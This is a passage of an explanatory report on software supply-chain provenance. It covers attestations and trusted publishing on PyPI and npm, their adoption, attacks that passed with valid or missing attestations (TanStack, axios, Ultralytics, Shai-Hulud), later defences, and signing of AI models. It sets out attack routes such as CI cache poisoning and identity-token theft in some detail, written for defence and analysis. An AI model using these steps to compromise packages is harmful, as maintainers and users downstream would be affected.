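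The attestation also lets users check for themselves where a file came from. PyPI gets this information from the identity token but cannot easily prove it to anyone else, because, as Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains, it must keep the token secret. Without an attestation, PyPI could state the file's origin, but users would have to trust that the statement was accurate.

### From an optional flag to the default

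npm and PyPI started from opposite ends in the same week. On 19 April 2023 npm, which GitHub owns, began to accept provenance (GitHub (2023)), but maintainers still needed a token to upload. The next day PyPI's *Introducing 'Trusted Publishers'* (2023) announced trusted publishing, but without attestations.

To attach provenance to an npm package, a maintainer had to build it on GitHub Actions and add the option `--provenance` to the publishing command. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) explains that the feature was a response to takeovers of popular packages such as UAParser.js, in which attackers usually stole credentials and published a malicious version without changing the source code. The registry checked the signature and the signer's identity before it accepted a package. By September, when the feature left its test phase, GitLab's build service could produce provenance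 too, though only for public packages built from public repositories.

PyPI made automatic attestations the default from the start for projects that used GitHub Actions, trusted publishing and the official publishing tool. Its attestation standard, PEP 740, took effect for most users on 29 October 2024, and PyPI announced it on 14 November. Trail of Bits, which also did much of this work, calls the default "a key design constraint".

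npm caught up in July 2025. GitHub introduced trusted publishing for npm packages and made provenance automatic for anyone who used it, unless they turned it off or built from a private repository. In 2024 GitHub had also launched artifact attestations, which let a workflow sign a statement about any file it builds, including files that never reach a package registry.

Other registries took some of the same steps. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, lists six that support trusted publishing: PyPI, npm, RubyGems, crates.io (for Rust), NuGet (for .NET) and Packagist (for PHP). But trusted publishing does not always produce an attestation. Santos-Grueiro found that crates.io publishes an unsigned record of the repository, build run and commit, so users have to trust the registry. Maven Central still requires PGP signatures but accepts Sigstore ones alongside them.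 Steindler (2025), in *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems*, includes Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, among the services moving to build attestations. Homebrew builds most of its packages itself, so it can sign them without requiring changes from each project.

Companies and a government agency paid for most of this work. Google's open-source security team funded both trusted publishing and attestations on PyPI, and Trail of Bits did much of the programming. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body that supports open-source software, helped fund the design of PEP 740. GitHub's staff built npm's version, and both registries use Sigstore's free public service. The work also depended partly on Sviatoslav Sydorenko and other volunteers, who maintain the official tool that uploads packages from GitHub to PyPI.

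### How many packages have attestations

Within a few weeks of attestations becoming the default, maintainers uploaded more than 20,000 of them to PyPI, most presumably without doing anything new. By comparison, they had uploaded about 50,000 PGP signatures in the three years before PyPI dropped them.

Later figures count different things, so the denominators matter.

| Date | What was counted | Result |
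| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | 241,000 files added to PyPI that month | About 10% came through trusted publishing |
| November 2024 | The 360 most-downloaded PyPI projects | 20 had published attestations |
| October 2025 | 377,000 files added to PyPI that month | Over 25% came through trusted publishing |
| 2025 | All uploads to PyPI, over 3.9 million files | Over 20% came through trusted publishing, and 17% had an attestation |
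| September 2026 | 168 PyPI packages with regular releases | 40% had an attestation on at least one release since April 2024 |
| September 2026 | 166 npm packages with regular releases | 43% had provenance on at least one release since April 2024 |

The monthly figures come from PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025), the yearly figures from PyPI (2025), and the 2026 figures from Santos-Grueiro. The count of 20 projects out of 360 comes from the forum thread *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. That count understates early adoption because about two-thirds of the projects had not released anything since the change. Among those that had, roughly one in six had published an attestation.

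More than 50,000 PyPI projects were using trusted publishing by the end of 2025. That was fewer than one in ten, since PyPI had over 520,000 packages in April 2024 and gained another 130,000 in 2025. These projects accounted for over a fifth of uploads, which suggests that active projects adopted trusted publishing first. The 2026 samples are weighted even further towards active projects.

Adoption was slower where maintainers had to opt in to attestations. Sigstore (2023) reported that just over 3,800 projects used the `--provenance` option during npm's five-month test phase. It also reported that npm received about 40,000 new releases a day. Santos-Grueiro found keyless signatures on 5.9% of sampled releases on RubyGems and 0.1% on Maven Central.

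### Mandates, tools and incidents

Registry policy may also explain earlier differences in signing. Schorlemmer and colleagues tested this with releases from 2015 to 2023 of about 475,000 packages on PyPI, Maven Central, Docker Hub and Hugging Face. Their data end before PyPI offered attestations and mostly concern PGP and Docker Hub's own signing tool.

The researchers could not randomly assign maintainers to registries with different rules, so they studied events instead. If a registry's policy affects signing, a change of policy should change signing on that registry but not on the others. If attacks or government orders affect signing, it should rise on several registries at once. The researchers looked for changes within six months of each event, first by eye and then, for the events below, with statistical tests. They left out Hugging Face because hardly anyone signed there.

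| Event | PyPI | Maven Central | Docker Hub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyPI removes signatures from its web pages, March 2018 | Significant fall | No significant change | Significant but small change |
| Attack on Docker Hub, April 2019 | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Docker Hub shows more about each image, September 2019 | No significant change | No significant change | Significant rise |
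| SolarWinds, December 2020 | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

After the attack on Docker Hub, over 100,000 users had to secure their accounts, but signing did not noticeably increase. Schorlemmer and colleagues also saw no effect from Log4Shell, the 2021 executive order or the launch of SLSA. They concluded that registry operators control the strongest incentives.

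For mandates, that conclusion rests on one registry, Maven Central. Its rule is ten years older than the data, so the study can't compare signing before and after the rule. But maintainers signed nearly everything there and almost nothing on the other registries, and it is hard to think of another explanation for such a gap. The evidence that a dedicated tool prevents bad signatures also comes from a single registry, Docker Hub.

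The before-and-after results are less certain. PyPI's change to its web pages was followed by a significant change on Docker Hub, where it should have had no effect, so the test can evidently pick up coincidences. Docker Hub's own update did not require or recommend signing, and something else may have caused the rise in signing that followed. The researchers say their tests show only correlation.

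The study was also unlikely to detect an effect of SolarWinds. Almost everyone on Maven Central already signed, and PyPI was de-emphasizing signatures. The attack gave maintainers little reason to start signing, since the altered Orion updates had valid signatures. Even so, the results for Maven Central and Docker Hub would have been significant at the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers had set a stricter one of 1%. The differences were also small.

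Attacks can also increase signing indirectly. GitHub cited thefts of npm credentials as a reason for building npm's provenance feature, and maintainers then adopted it because the registry offered it. A study that looks for a jump in signing within six months of an attack would miss this effect. The most plausible explanation is that attacks seldom persuade volunteers to sign, but can persuade the companies that run and fund registries to make signing easy.

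Schorlemmer and colleagues predicted that a registry with both a mandate and a dedicated signing tool would get many signatures of good quality. PyPI made signing the default instead of requiring it, and provided a tool that does it. In 2023, maintainers had signed 0.2% of the PyPI files in the study. Two years later, 17% of uploads had an attestation, a large increase but still far below the rate at Maven Central, which requires signatures.

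### Who checks them

PyPI and npm verify attestations when a package is uploaded. PyPI rejects any attestation whose signature is invalid or whose signer does not match the project's trusted publisher, so it does not accumulate unusable signatures as it did with PGP. But the usual installers do not repeat this check, so users who rely on it must trust the registry to have done it and to serve the right file afterwards.

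| Installer | Default | What a user can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pip and uv (Python) | No check | Run a separate verification program |
| npm | No check | Run `npm audit signatures` after installation |
| pnpm | No check | Turn on a rule against releases with weaker evidence than earlier ones |

When PyPI launched attestations, installers did not check them, which Trail of Bits called unacceptable as a permanent arrangement. It was planning a way for users to add verification to pip. In the longer term, it wanted installers to record which workflow had signed a package and stop if a later version came from a different workflow or had no attestation.

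Some Python developers doubted that unchecked attestations were worth much. In the forum thread *New OIDC providers for Trusted Publishing*, one complained that "everyone thinks they mean more than they do", and that nobody who urged him to earn PyPI's "verified" mark could name an attack it blocked. A defender gave two uses that don't depend on installers checking attestations. PyPI can stop a package from posing as the product of a well-known repository, and investigators can reconstruct exactly when and how an attacker published a malicious release. The defender agreed that an attestation is not a sign of quality. Its main value to users would come from noticing when it changes or disappears, which would require their installers to check it.

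### Projects that do not use GitHub

PyPI's default at first covered only projects that built on GitHub Actions. On the day of the announcement, a developer asked about projects hosted elsewhere and learned that GitLab support would come soon, followed by support for other services. Some critics accused PyPI of deliberately favouring GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, a main developer of the feature, answered them in an essay that Willison (2024) quotes. He argued that security at scale "means meeting users where they are". PyPI had limited engineering time, and most of its users already used large commercial services and did not particularly care about security. He conceded that this approach favours such services, and said that people in open source can and should work against that bias, but not for the sake of ideological purity.

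PyPI widened its support, but slowly for projects that run their own servers. A year after launching trusted publishing, it added GitLab's public service, Google Cloud and ActiveState (PyPI, *Expanding Trusted Publisher Support*, 2024). Attestations became available for all of these in 2025. By April 2024 a developer had requested support for self-hosted GitLab so that projects at the physics laboratory CERN could use trusted publishing (di, *Trusted Publishing*, 2024). PyPI began a trial of this support in November 2025, and its staff had to add each server by hand.

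Critics in the Python forum wanted PyPI to accept any build service and let users decide which ones to trust. They argued that a project on an unsupported service will store a long-lived token there instead, so a break-in at that service would do more damage. A defender of PyPI's policy agreed that supporting more services could reduce harm, but said the benefit did not justify the effort. Each service describes its workflows differently, so PyPI would have to write and maintain code for a service that might publish 15 packages. A small service would also have to guard its own signing keys, which is not much easier than guarding a token. The defender thought popular services such as Forgejo, an open-source alternative to GitHub, deserved support.

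That is a reasonable way to spend limited engineering time, but it has concentrated trust in one company. Santos-Grueiro found that nearly all the keyless identities in the five registries came from GitHub Actions. For a typical npm package, GitHub now hosts the source code, runs the build, vouches for the workflow's identity and operates the registry. Anyone who stole the keys GitHub uses to sign identities could obtain genuine certificates for almost any of these projects. Sigstore's public logs would help investigators find those certificates later.

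The pressure to use GitHub is stronger on npm than on PyPI, where a maintainer can still upload with an ordinary token and go without an attestation. One maintainer who wanted to leave GitHub wrote in the same forum thread that npm's restrictions on tokens "essentially" forced him to stay, unless he stored his account password and the key for his login codes on his build machines. He somewhat overstated the problem, because npm's trusted publishing also worked with GitLab's public service, but at launch it did not work with self-hosted build servers.

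Even projects on GitHub sometimes had to keep a long-lived token, because npm allowed only one trusted workflow per package until September 2026. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers who published test and stable versions from separate workflows had to find a workaround or keep a token for one of them. Anyone who stole that token could upload a package without using the trusted workflow.

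## 2024 to 2026: attacks on packages with valid attestations

From December 2024 onwards, attackers published several batches of malicious packages with genuine attestations. They got into a project's repository or build workflow and published with the project's real signing identity. Other attackers stole npm logins or tokens and uploaded packages with no attestation, and the usual installers accepted those too.

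How much an attestation could have revealed depends on where the attacker got in. If each kind of attack had hit tidetable, the programmer at the port authority would have found the following.

| Attacker's way in | Real cases | What she would have found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A maintainer is the attacker | XZ Utils, 2024 | A valid attestation for a malicious commit in the right repository |
| Stolen login or token for the registry | Shai-Hulud, 2025; axios, 2026 | No attestation, although earlier versions of tidetable had one |
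| Stolen access to the repository | dforge-mcp, 2026 | A valid attestation for the thief's commit in the right repository |
| Hijacked build workflow | Ultralytics, 2024; TanStack, 2026 | A valid attestation for a harmless commit in the right repository |

### A maintainer as the attacker

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In early 2024, one of its maintainers put a backdoor into two releases. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) notes that the malicious code was in a binary archive file, which people and scanning tools cannot easily review.

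No attestation can show that a maintainer is dishonest. This maintainer had the right to commit code and publish releases, and so would have passed any identity check. Build provenance might have made the attack a little harder. The maintainer had packed the release archives by hand and added a script that was not in the public repository. A hosted build would have used the repository's files, so the maintainer would have had to put the script there, where other people could see it. SLSA's Source L4, which requires two trusted people to agree to every change, comes closer to addressing the problem, but a second reviewer who could not read the binary file might have approved it anyway.

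### Stolen logins and missing attestations

On 14 September 2025, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm spreading through npm. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, the worm used maintainers' accounts to add malicious scripts to popular packages. When someone installed one of these packages, the scripts stole more passwords and tokens. GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm.

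A worm that uploads with a stolen token skips the project's build workflow, so the releases it uploads usually lack provenance. Users can notice that provenance is missing only if earlier releases had it. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed malicious releases of two packages from the Shai-Hulud attacks of 2025, and neither package had provenance for its earlier releases.

axios, a widely used package for sending web requests, did have earlier evidence. On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions from the lead maintainer's npm account. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, quotes the maintainer's own account of how it happened. The attacker posed as a company founder, invited the maintainer to a convincing fake workspace and a video meeting, and got them to install malware. When users reported the malicious versions on GitHub, the attacker deleted their reports.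 npm removed both versions less than three hours after the first one appeared.

Datadog Security Labs found from npm's public records that the previous axios version, 1.14.0, had come from the project's trusted publisher, while the malicious 1.14.1 came from an ordinary user session. VentureBeat attributes the malicious release to an old token that the project had kept alongside trusted publishing. Whatever the cause, axios had adopted a safer way to publish but still allowed the old one, and npm did not reject releases that lacked the usual provenance.

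Missing provenance can be a sign of an attack even when the attackers have reached a project's workflow. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) describes a 2025 attack on Nx, a build tool, in which the attackers got code into the GitHub workflow but published the malicious package without provenance.

### Ultralytics and TanStack: hijacked builds

In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. They tampered with a cache that the build used, so the first two versions came through the project's real release workflow with valid attestations. They published the other two, which had no attestations, using an old PyPI token that the project had never revoked. Ultralytics' chief executive said the attack appeared to have bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. According to Socket, a software security company, William Woodruff of Trail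 of Bits replied that the attestations were valid and that the project's own workflow was at fault.

The attack on TanStack's JavaScript libraries took a similar route on a larger scale. On 11 May 2026 the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, as InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports. SLSA describes four steps:

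1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. A workflow that measures the size of TanStack's packages ran the proposed code automatically, with the project's own privileges.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache that TanStack's workflows shared.
3. The release workflow later loaded those files, and the attacker's code copied the workflow's identity token from the build machine's memory.
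4. The attacker's code used the identity token to obtain signing certificates and upload the packages to npm.

The attacker did not need to steal an npm token, according to traeai's *Postmortem*, a summary of TanStack's account. All 84 versions had valid provenance that named TanStack's real repository, release workflow and main branch. As at SolarWinds, the malicious code entered during the build. A user who followed all four steps of the check described for tidetable would have accepted the packages.

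The one warning sign outside the attestations was that both workflow runs that published the packages failed. They failed because TanStack's tests caught a problem, but by then the attacker's code had already uploaded the packages. Standard verification tools do not check whether a run succeeded. According to SLSA, an alert for releases from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

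The worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was hit through TanStack on the same day. Its outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

The Ultralytics attack put malicious packages with valid provenance on PyPI 17 months before the TanStack attack, so some reports were wrong to call TanStack the first such case on any package registry. TanStack could still be the first on npm, or the first with provenance in SLSA's format, since PyPI's default attestations use a simpler format.

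### Was it Build L2 or L3?

Several reports also said that the TanStack packages had "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build L2. The attack relied on a tampered cache and an exposed signing identity. An L3 platform must prevent both, so the project concluded that L3 would have blocked this attack path.

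SLSA's answer is convincing, since both rules were already in version 1.0. The SLSA level depends on how well the build platform isolates its builds, which nobody can judge from the signature alone. The reports had mistakenly treated a valid signature as proof of a high level.

Reaching L3 is harder for maintainers than the reply may suggest. On GitHub, a project must use a shared build workflow instead of writing its own. This protects the build from the project's own developers, but everyone must then trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

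SLSA also listed problems that its build levels do not address:

- a workflow that runs strangers' code or has more privileges than it needs
- source code or build instructions that are themselves malicious
- known vulnerabilities in the source code
- dependencies that somebody has already compromised
- the decision about whether the recorded evidence is good enough

The attack on TanStack began with an unsafe workflow, which L3 would not have fixed. The attacker might have used that workflow to steal other credentials instead. SLSA's Source track covers part of the problem of malicious source code.

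### Later cases, and a flaw in trusted publishing

On 28 August 2026, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious versions of an npm package, all with valid provenance. Socket considered them part of the same campaign as the TanStack attack.

Twelve days later, an attacker got into the account of the maintainer of dforge-mcp, a small npm package. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an analysis by the security company CloudSEK. The attacker changed the release workflow so that it could publish without anyone's approval, committed malicious code, and let GitHub build and sign the package. The malicious version remained the latest for about 36 minutes. CloudSEK commented, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."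 L3 isolation would not have helped, because the platform correctly built the commit it received. A rule that a second person must approve changes to the release workflow might have helped. Large companies were also victims in 2026. In June, attackers hijacked the group of npm packages published under Red Hat's name to steal cloud credentials.

In October, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed a way to publish other people's packages without stealing anything. When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the repository's name but, unlike PyPI, not a permanent ID number. Anyone who registered an abandoned name and created a workflow with the right filename could therefore publish a new version of the package. Its attestation would show the repository name that users expected.

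Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that a flaw in npm's trusted publishing left over 1,500 packages vulnerable to takeover. Together they had more than a million downloads a month. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that it affected only repositories that had not yet been used to publish a version. Bloom reported the flaw in June, and on 2 October GitHub announced that unused configurations would expire after 48 hours. The first successful release now ties a configuration to the repository's permanent identity.

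### Why a security fix can look like an attack

An installer could have caught the axios attack by comparing each release with earlier ones, as pnpm's optional rule does. Santos-Grueiro provides the best evidence on how well this works. The rule also blocks some legitimate releases, such as fixes that maintainers published by hand for older versions.

Santos-Grueiro also tested the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. It flagged 17 of them, from five attacks, including those on axios and Nx. The packages in the other seven attacks had no earlier evidence to compare the malicious releases against. Only 17.5% of the 1,654 npm packages attacked between April 2023 and September 2026 had such evidence, meaning provenance or a trusted publisher, before the attack. The 95% interval is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%, because two large campaigns account for about half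 of the packages with earlier evidence. The share should rise as more projects adopt trusted publishing.

Attackers could have got 15 flagged releases past the rule. For 13 of them, the attacker would only have needed provenance from their own repository. For the other two, the axios releases, the attacker controlled the maintainer's account and could have replaced the trusted publisher.

Comparing signers' identities across releases would close part of this gap, but it can cause many false alarms. When Santos-Grueiro compared the full identity in each certificate, 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases set off an alert. The identity often includes the version label, which changes with each release. Ignoring the label and the branch name reduced the share to 13.9%.

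A harder problem is that a legitimate update and an attack can leave almost identical records. The maintainers of axios had published version 0.30.3 by hand for users of an older version of the package. The attacker then published 0.30.4, which left a nearly identical record.

| npm's record | 0.30.3, from the maintainers | 0.30.4, from the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing account | Lead maintainer's | Lead maintainer's |
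| Provenance | None | None |
| Account's email address | Original | Changed by the attacker |

Only the email address differs, and an attacker who controls the account can leave it unchanged. pnpm's rule flags both releases. Some users asked pnpm to compare releases only within the same major version, so that it would stop blocking fixes for older major versions. A pnpm maintainer objected that someone with a stolen token can publish under any version number. Santos-Grueiro's test supports both sides. The change would allow up to 59 of the 92 installations that the rule had blocked, but it would let through three more malicious releases, including axios 0.30.4.

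Maintainers can prevent the problem by publishing every release through the same workflow. In April 2026 the maintainers of uuid, a package that generates identifiers, fixed one vulnerability in three older versions on the same day. They published two of the fixes through their trusted publisher and one by hand, and pnpm blocked only the manual release. Five days later they republished that fix through the trusted publisher, and pnpm accepted it.

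None of this helps against a hijacked workflow. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that were released through the projects' own trusted publishers, and pnpm's rule flagged none of them.

### Fewer tokens and a human approval step

GitHub had planned to let trusted publishing spread on npm at its own pace, but after Shai-Hulud it said that attackers were not waiting and announced stricter rules for logins and tokens. On 9 December 2025 it permanently revoked npm's classic tokens, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). A maintainer who logs in to npm from the command line now gets a two-hour session, and newer tokens that can publish packages expire after at most 90 days. The September plan had proposed a seven-day limit for those tokens.

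Maintainers could still create tokens that let automated workflows publish without a second login factor, such as a security key. The Hacker News reports that these tokens will lose the ability to publish directly in January 2027. In Santos-Grueiro's test cases, a complete ban on publishing with tokens would have stopped all 20 releases for which the attacker had only a stolen token, but none of the 21 that came from a stolen account.

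npm's other main repair adds a person to the release process. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced it on 22 May, 11 days after the attack on TanStack. The workflow uploads a new version to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. A project can limit its trusted publisher to this queue, so that even a stolen workflow identity cannot publish directly. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* (2026) notes that the upload itself works with any token and needs no second factor, so automated builds can run as before.

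If TanStack had used this setting, the 84 malicious versions would have waited in the queue, where a maintainer would probably have noticed them. The setting is less useful when a maintainer expects a release. If an attacker tampers with the build of a planned version, its name and provenance look normal, and the maintainer might approve it without examining the contents. An attacker who controls a maintainer's computer, as in the axios case, may also be able to approve a release. Projects have to turn staged publishing on. Since version 11.5, pnpm's rule has ranked staged releases above all others, so a project that stages one release has to stage every later one or risk pnpm blocking it.

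GitHub also made its build service safer. The Hacker News' *GitHub Updates actions/checkout to Block Common Pwn Request Attack Patterns* (2026) reports that since 18 June 2026, the latest version of GitHub's standard tool for fetching source code has blocked common forms of the unsafe pattern that let the attacker into TanStack's workflow. GitHub also introduced a read-only mode for its build cache, in which a workflow can load shared files but not add any. Version 12 of npm's installer no longer runs packages' installation scripts, which Shai-Hulud used to spread, unless the user allows them. Many of these changes alter defaults instead of adding options, as InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out, and defaults also did the most to spread attestations.

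TanStack tightened its workflows and considered no longer accepting code proposals from outsiders. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that the team was divided because many maintainers start out as outsiders proposing a change.

### Waiting periods and independent rebuilding

Users can avoid many malicious releases by waiting before they install new ones. The 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. An installer that refused every release less than a day old would have blocked 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have blocked 40. pnpm's rule on weaker evidence flagged only 17, but these included all five that a one-day wait would have let through. Since version 11, pnpm has waited one day by default, but it still installs a newer release if no older one fits. If users set the waiting period themselves, pnpm enforces it strictly.

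Waiting before installing a new release doesn't require signatures, so it also works for packages that have never had an attestation and against hijacked builds. But it delays urgent security fixes, and it only helps if somebody notices the attack during the wait. Outsiders spotted the malicious axios release within about 40 minutes, but a week's delay would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, who had the back door for months before anyone found it.

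Independent rebuilding, which could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, is a more direct defence against hijacked builds, because the attacker's cached files do not exist on the rebuilder's machines. SLSA suggests that users could download packages from such a rebuilder or compare its files with the originals. A clean rebuild of TanStack would have differed from the malicious packages, but a rebuild of dforge-mcp would have reproduced the malicious code, because the attacker had committed it to the repository. Rebuilders also need to find the source code, and Solarin and colleagues found that between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry, had no valid repository address.

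### Attestations as evidence after an attack

Some developers concluded from these attacks that provenance can do harm. The blog Adventures in Nodeland argues that when an attacker has taken over a maintainer's identity, provenance is "worse than useless" because it makes a malicious package look trustworthy. This is a fair warning about green check marks and rules that accept any valid signature. But the usual installers do not check provenance, so probably few people installed the TanStack packages because of their provenance.

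Attestations have been more useful to investigators than to users. During the Ultralytics attack, PyPI's staff could tell from the attestations that the first malicious versions had come from the real workflow. The attackers must therefore have changed either the source code or the build, and investigators soon traced the problem to the cache. The later versions had no attestations and matched no activity in the repository, which pointed to a stolen token. PyPI then planned to help projects find and revoke tokens they no longer use. *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, which Martin-Jones wrote for Google's open-source security team, also credits attestations with helping people examine the attack while it was happening.

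Attestation records are hard for an attacker to erase. The person who took over the dforge-mcp account used malware that deleted itself from victims' disks as it ran, but the attestation is still in Sigstore's public log and identifies the malicious commit.

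## 2023 to 2026: signing AI models and recording how they were made

By 2026, AI developers had a common format for signing models, and NVIDIA was signing every model it published. These signatures show who released a model but rarely how it was trained. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, most uploads do not even name the model they started from.

### Training as a build

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In October 2023 Google proposed treating training as a build and the training data as a dependency, because training, like a software build, turns inputs into a file. Developers could then sign models with Sigstore and describe the training in SLSA provenance.

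Google argued that nobody can reliably find harmful behaviour by inspecting a model, so users need to know how the developer made it. A signature would reveal if someone had swapped a model on the site that distributes it. Provenance would help with other problems too. For example, if researchers found a flaw in a training program, companies could look up which models they had to retrain.

Google thought SLSA needed no special extensions for AI, although it still needed better ways to describe datasets and earlier models. Developers could start by training on an existing build platform such as GitHub Actions, but only if their models did not need specialised AI chips. Google's first experimental provenance tools covered only smaller models.

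The analogy works well for producing a record but less well for checking one. A training platform can sign a statement that it ran a certain program on certain data and produced weights with a certain digest. Anybody can rebuild tidetable in minutes and compare the result with the published file, but a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so few outsiders could afford to repeat it. A repeat would also probably produce different weights, because processors round numbers in slightly different ways and the differences build up over many steps.

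Rounding affects much smaller calculations too. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) recomputed a small model's calibration statistics, which compression programs use to judge how much each weight matters. They used the same weights, text and program version as the publisher, but none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. Their own results also differed between two types of processor.

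Training data is also harder to identify than a software dependency. Tidetable's calendar library has a name and a version, and anyone can download it. A training set may consist of web pages that have changed since the developer copied them, or of medical records that nobody else is allowed to see. A developer can publish the digest of a secret dataset so that an auditor can later check that they received the same file, but users cannot tell from the digest what the data contains.

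Most developers disclose much less than that. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Uploaders named a training dataset for only 7.1% of them and a base model for 29.6%. Nothing ties these names to a particular version of the data or the weights.

### One signature for many files

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing software on 4 April 2025. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. The signature format got its present name, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), that June.

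Models need their own signing format partly because of their size. NVIDIA's catalogue lists a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 131 gigabytes. A model also consists of several files that have to work together, such as the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which converts text into numbers. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different versions.

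Suppose Northlight, an invented company, releases a language model called gannet. The signing software goes through these steps, which CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe:

1. It computes a digest of every file. It can divide very large files into parts and process them at the same time.
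2. It writes the digests into a list, in a standard order and notation, as an in-toto statement.
3. It signs the whole list once. Northlight can use Sigstore's keyless signing, a company certificate or an ordinary key.
4. It saves the signed list as a separate file, so the model itself does not change.

In simplified form, the result looks like this:

```
signature             release workflow of northlight/gannet
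files
  weights-1           sha256: a41c...02be
  weights-2           sha256: 6f83...d915
  tokenizer           sha256: 0be7...71fa
  configuration       sha256: c25d...e348
```

A user who wants to check gannet tells the software which signer to expect. The software verifies the signature, computes the digests of the files on the user's disk and compares them with the list. CoSAI recommends checking straight after the download and again just before loading the model into memory.

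OMS uses in-toto's format, but so far the statement contains little more than the list of files and means roughly "we released these files together". Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0, called trusted provenance "a future step". In July 2026, OpenSSF's *Signing the Future Securing AI and ML Artifacts with Mihai Maruseac* described plans for a version 2 that would combine several kinds of security claim.

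### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs each model just before publication, and users verify the signature with a certificate from NVIDIA's website. NVIDIA could do this without persuading anyone else because it controls the publishing process and the catalogue.

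A signature added at publication does not show what happened to the model earlier. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between training and release, and recommends attestations at both points. It also matters who signs. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with the catalogue page for Llama 3.1, a Meta model. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but only Meta could sign a statement that these are the weights it trained.

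Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, tried a method closer to PyPI's. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which developers upload models as usual and Kaggle signs them automatically, using the logged-in user's identity. But Kaggle would both verify the uploader's identity and create the signature, so an intruder who controlled Kaggle could sign as any of its users.

Sigstore suggests that training software such as PyTorch could also sign a model whenever the developer saves it. This would make signing the default and protect the model before it reaches any website. In July 2026 OpenSSF still listed PyTorch as a future integration.

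Hugging Face matters more than either catalogue because of its size. It hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026). Its documentation that month listed security features including malware scanning and GPG signatures on individual changes, but no check of OMS signatures. Developers had hardly used the GPG signatures when Schorlemmer and colleagues measured their use in 2023. There seems to be no public count of the site's OMS-signed models.

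On 8 June 2026 Hugging Face introduced trusted publishing, which lets a build workflow upload a model with a token that lasts an hour (Hugging Face, *Changelog*, 2026). Hugging Face's documentation describes no attestation for models uploaded this way. But the site now receives the kind of workflow identity that PyPI's publishing tool uses to sign packages, so signing these models automatically would be a fairly small further step.

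Some developers sign models voluntarily. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore. To check a signature, users have to enter the expected IBM email address and login service. IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns that updates may break it.

### From signatures to training records

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that includes Google, NVIDIA, IBM, Microsoft and Anthropic, approved its paper on model signing in September 2025. The paper divides adoption into three levels. The examples below continue the earlier one, in which Quayside, the maker of berthplan, adapts gannet for ports.

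| Level | What it adds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Basic artifact integrity | A signature that ties the model's files to an identity | Northlight released these files |
| 2: Signature chaining and lineage | Signed links between a model and the models or other inputs it came from | Quayside made its model from Northlight's files |
| 3: Structured attestations, provenance and policy | Detailed claims that programs check against a company's rules | The port authority rejects models without a signed list of training data |

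NVIDIA's signatures and Kaggle's prototype are at level 1. At the higher levels, signers make claims about how they produced a model or about its properties, such as its test score. The signature proves who reported the score, but the test may have been poor. CoSAI leaves consumers to decide which signers they trust, and to stop trusting any that make false claims. This works only if somebody discovers that a claim is false, which may be difficult when it concerns a secret dataset.

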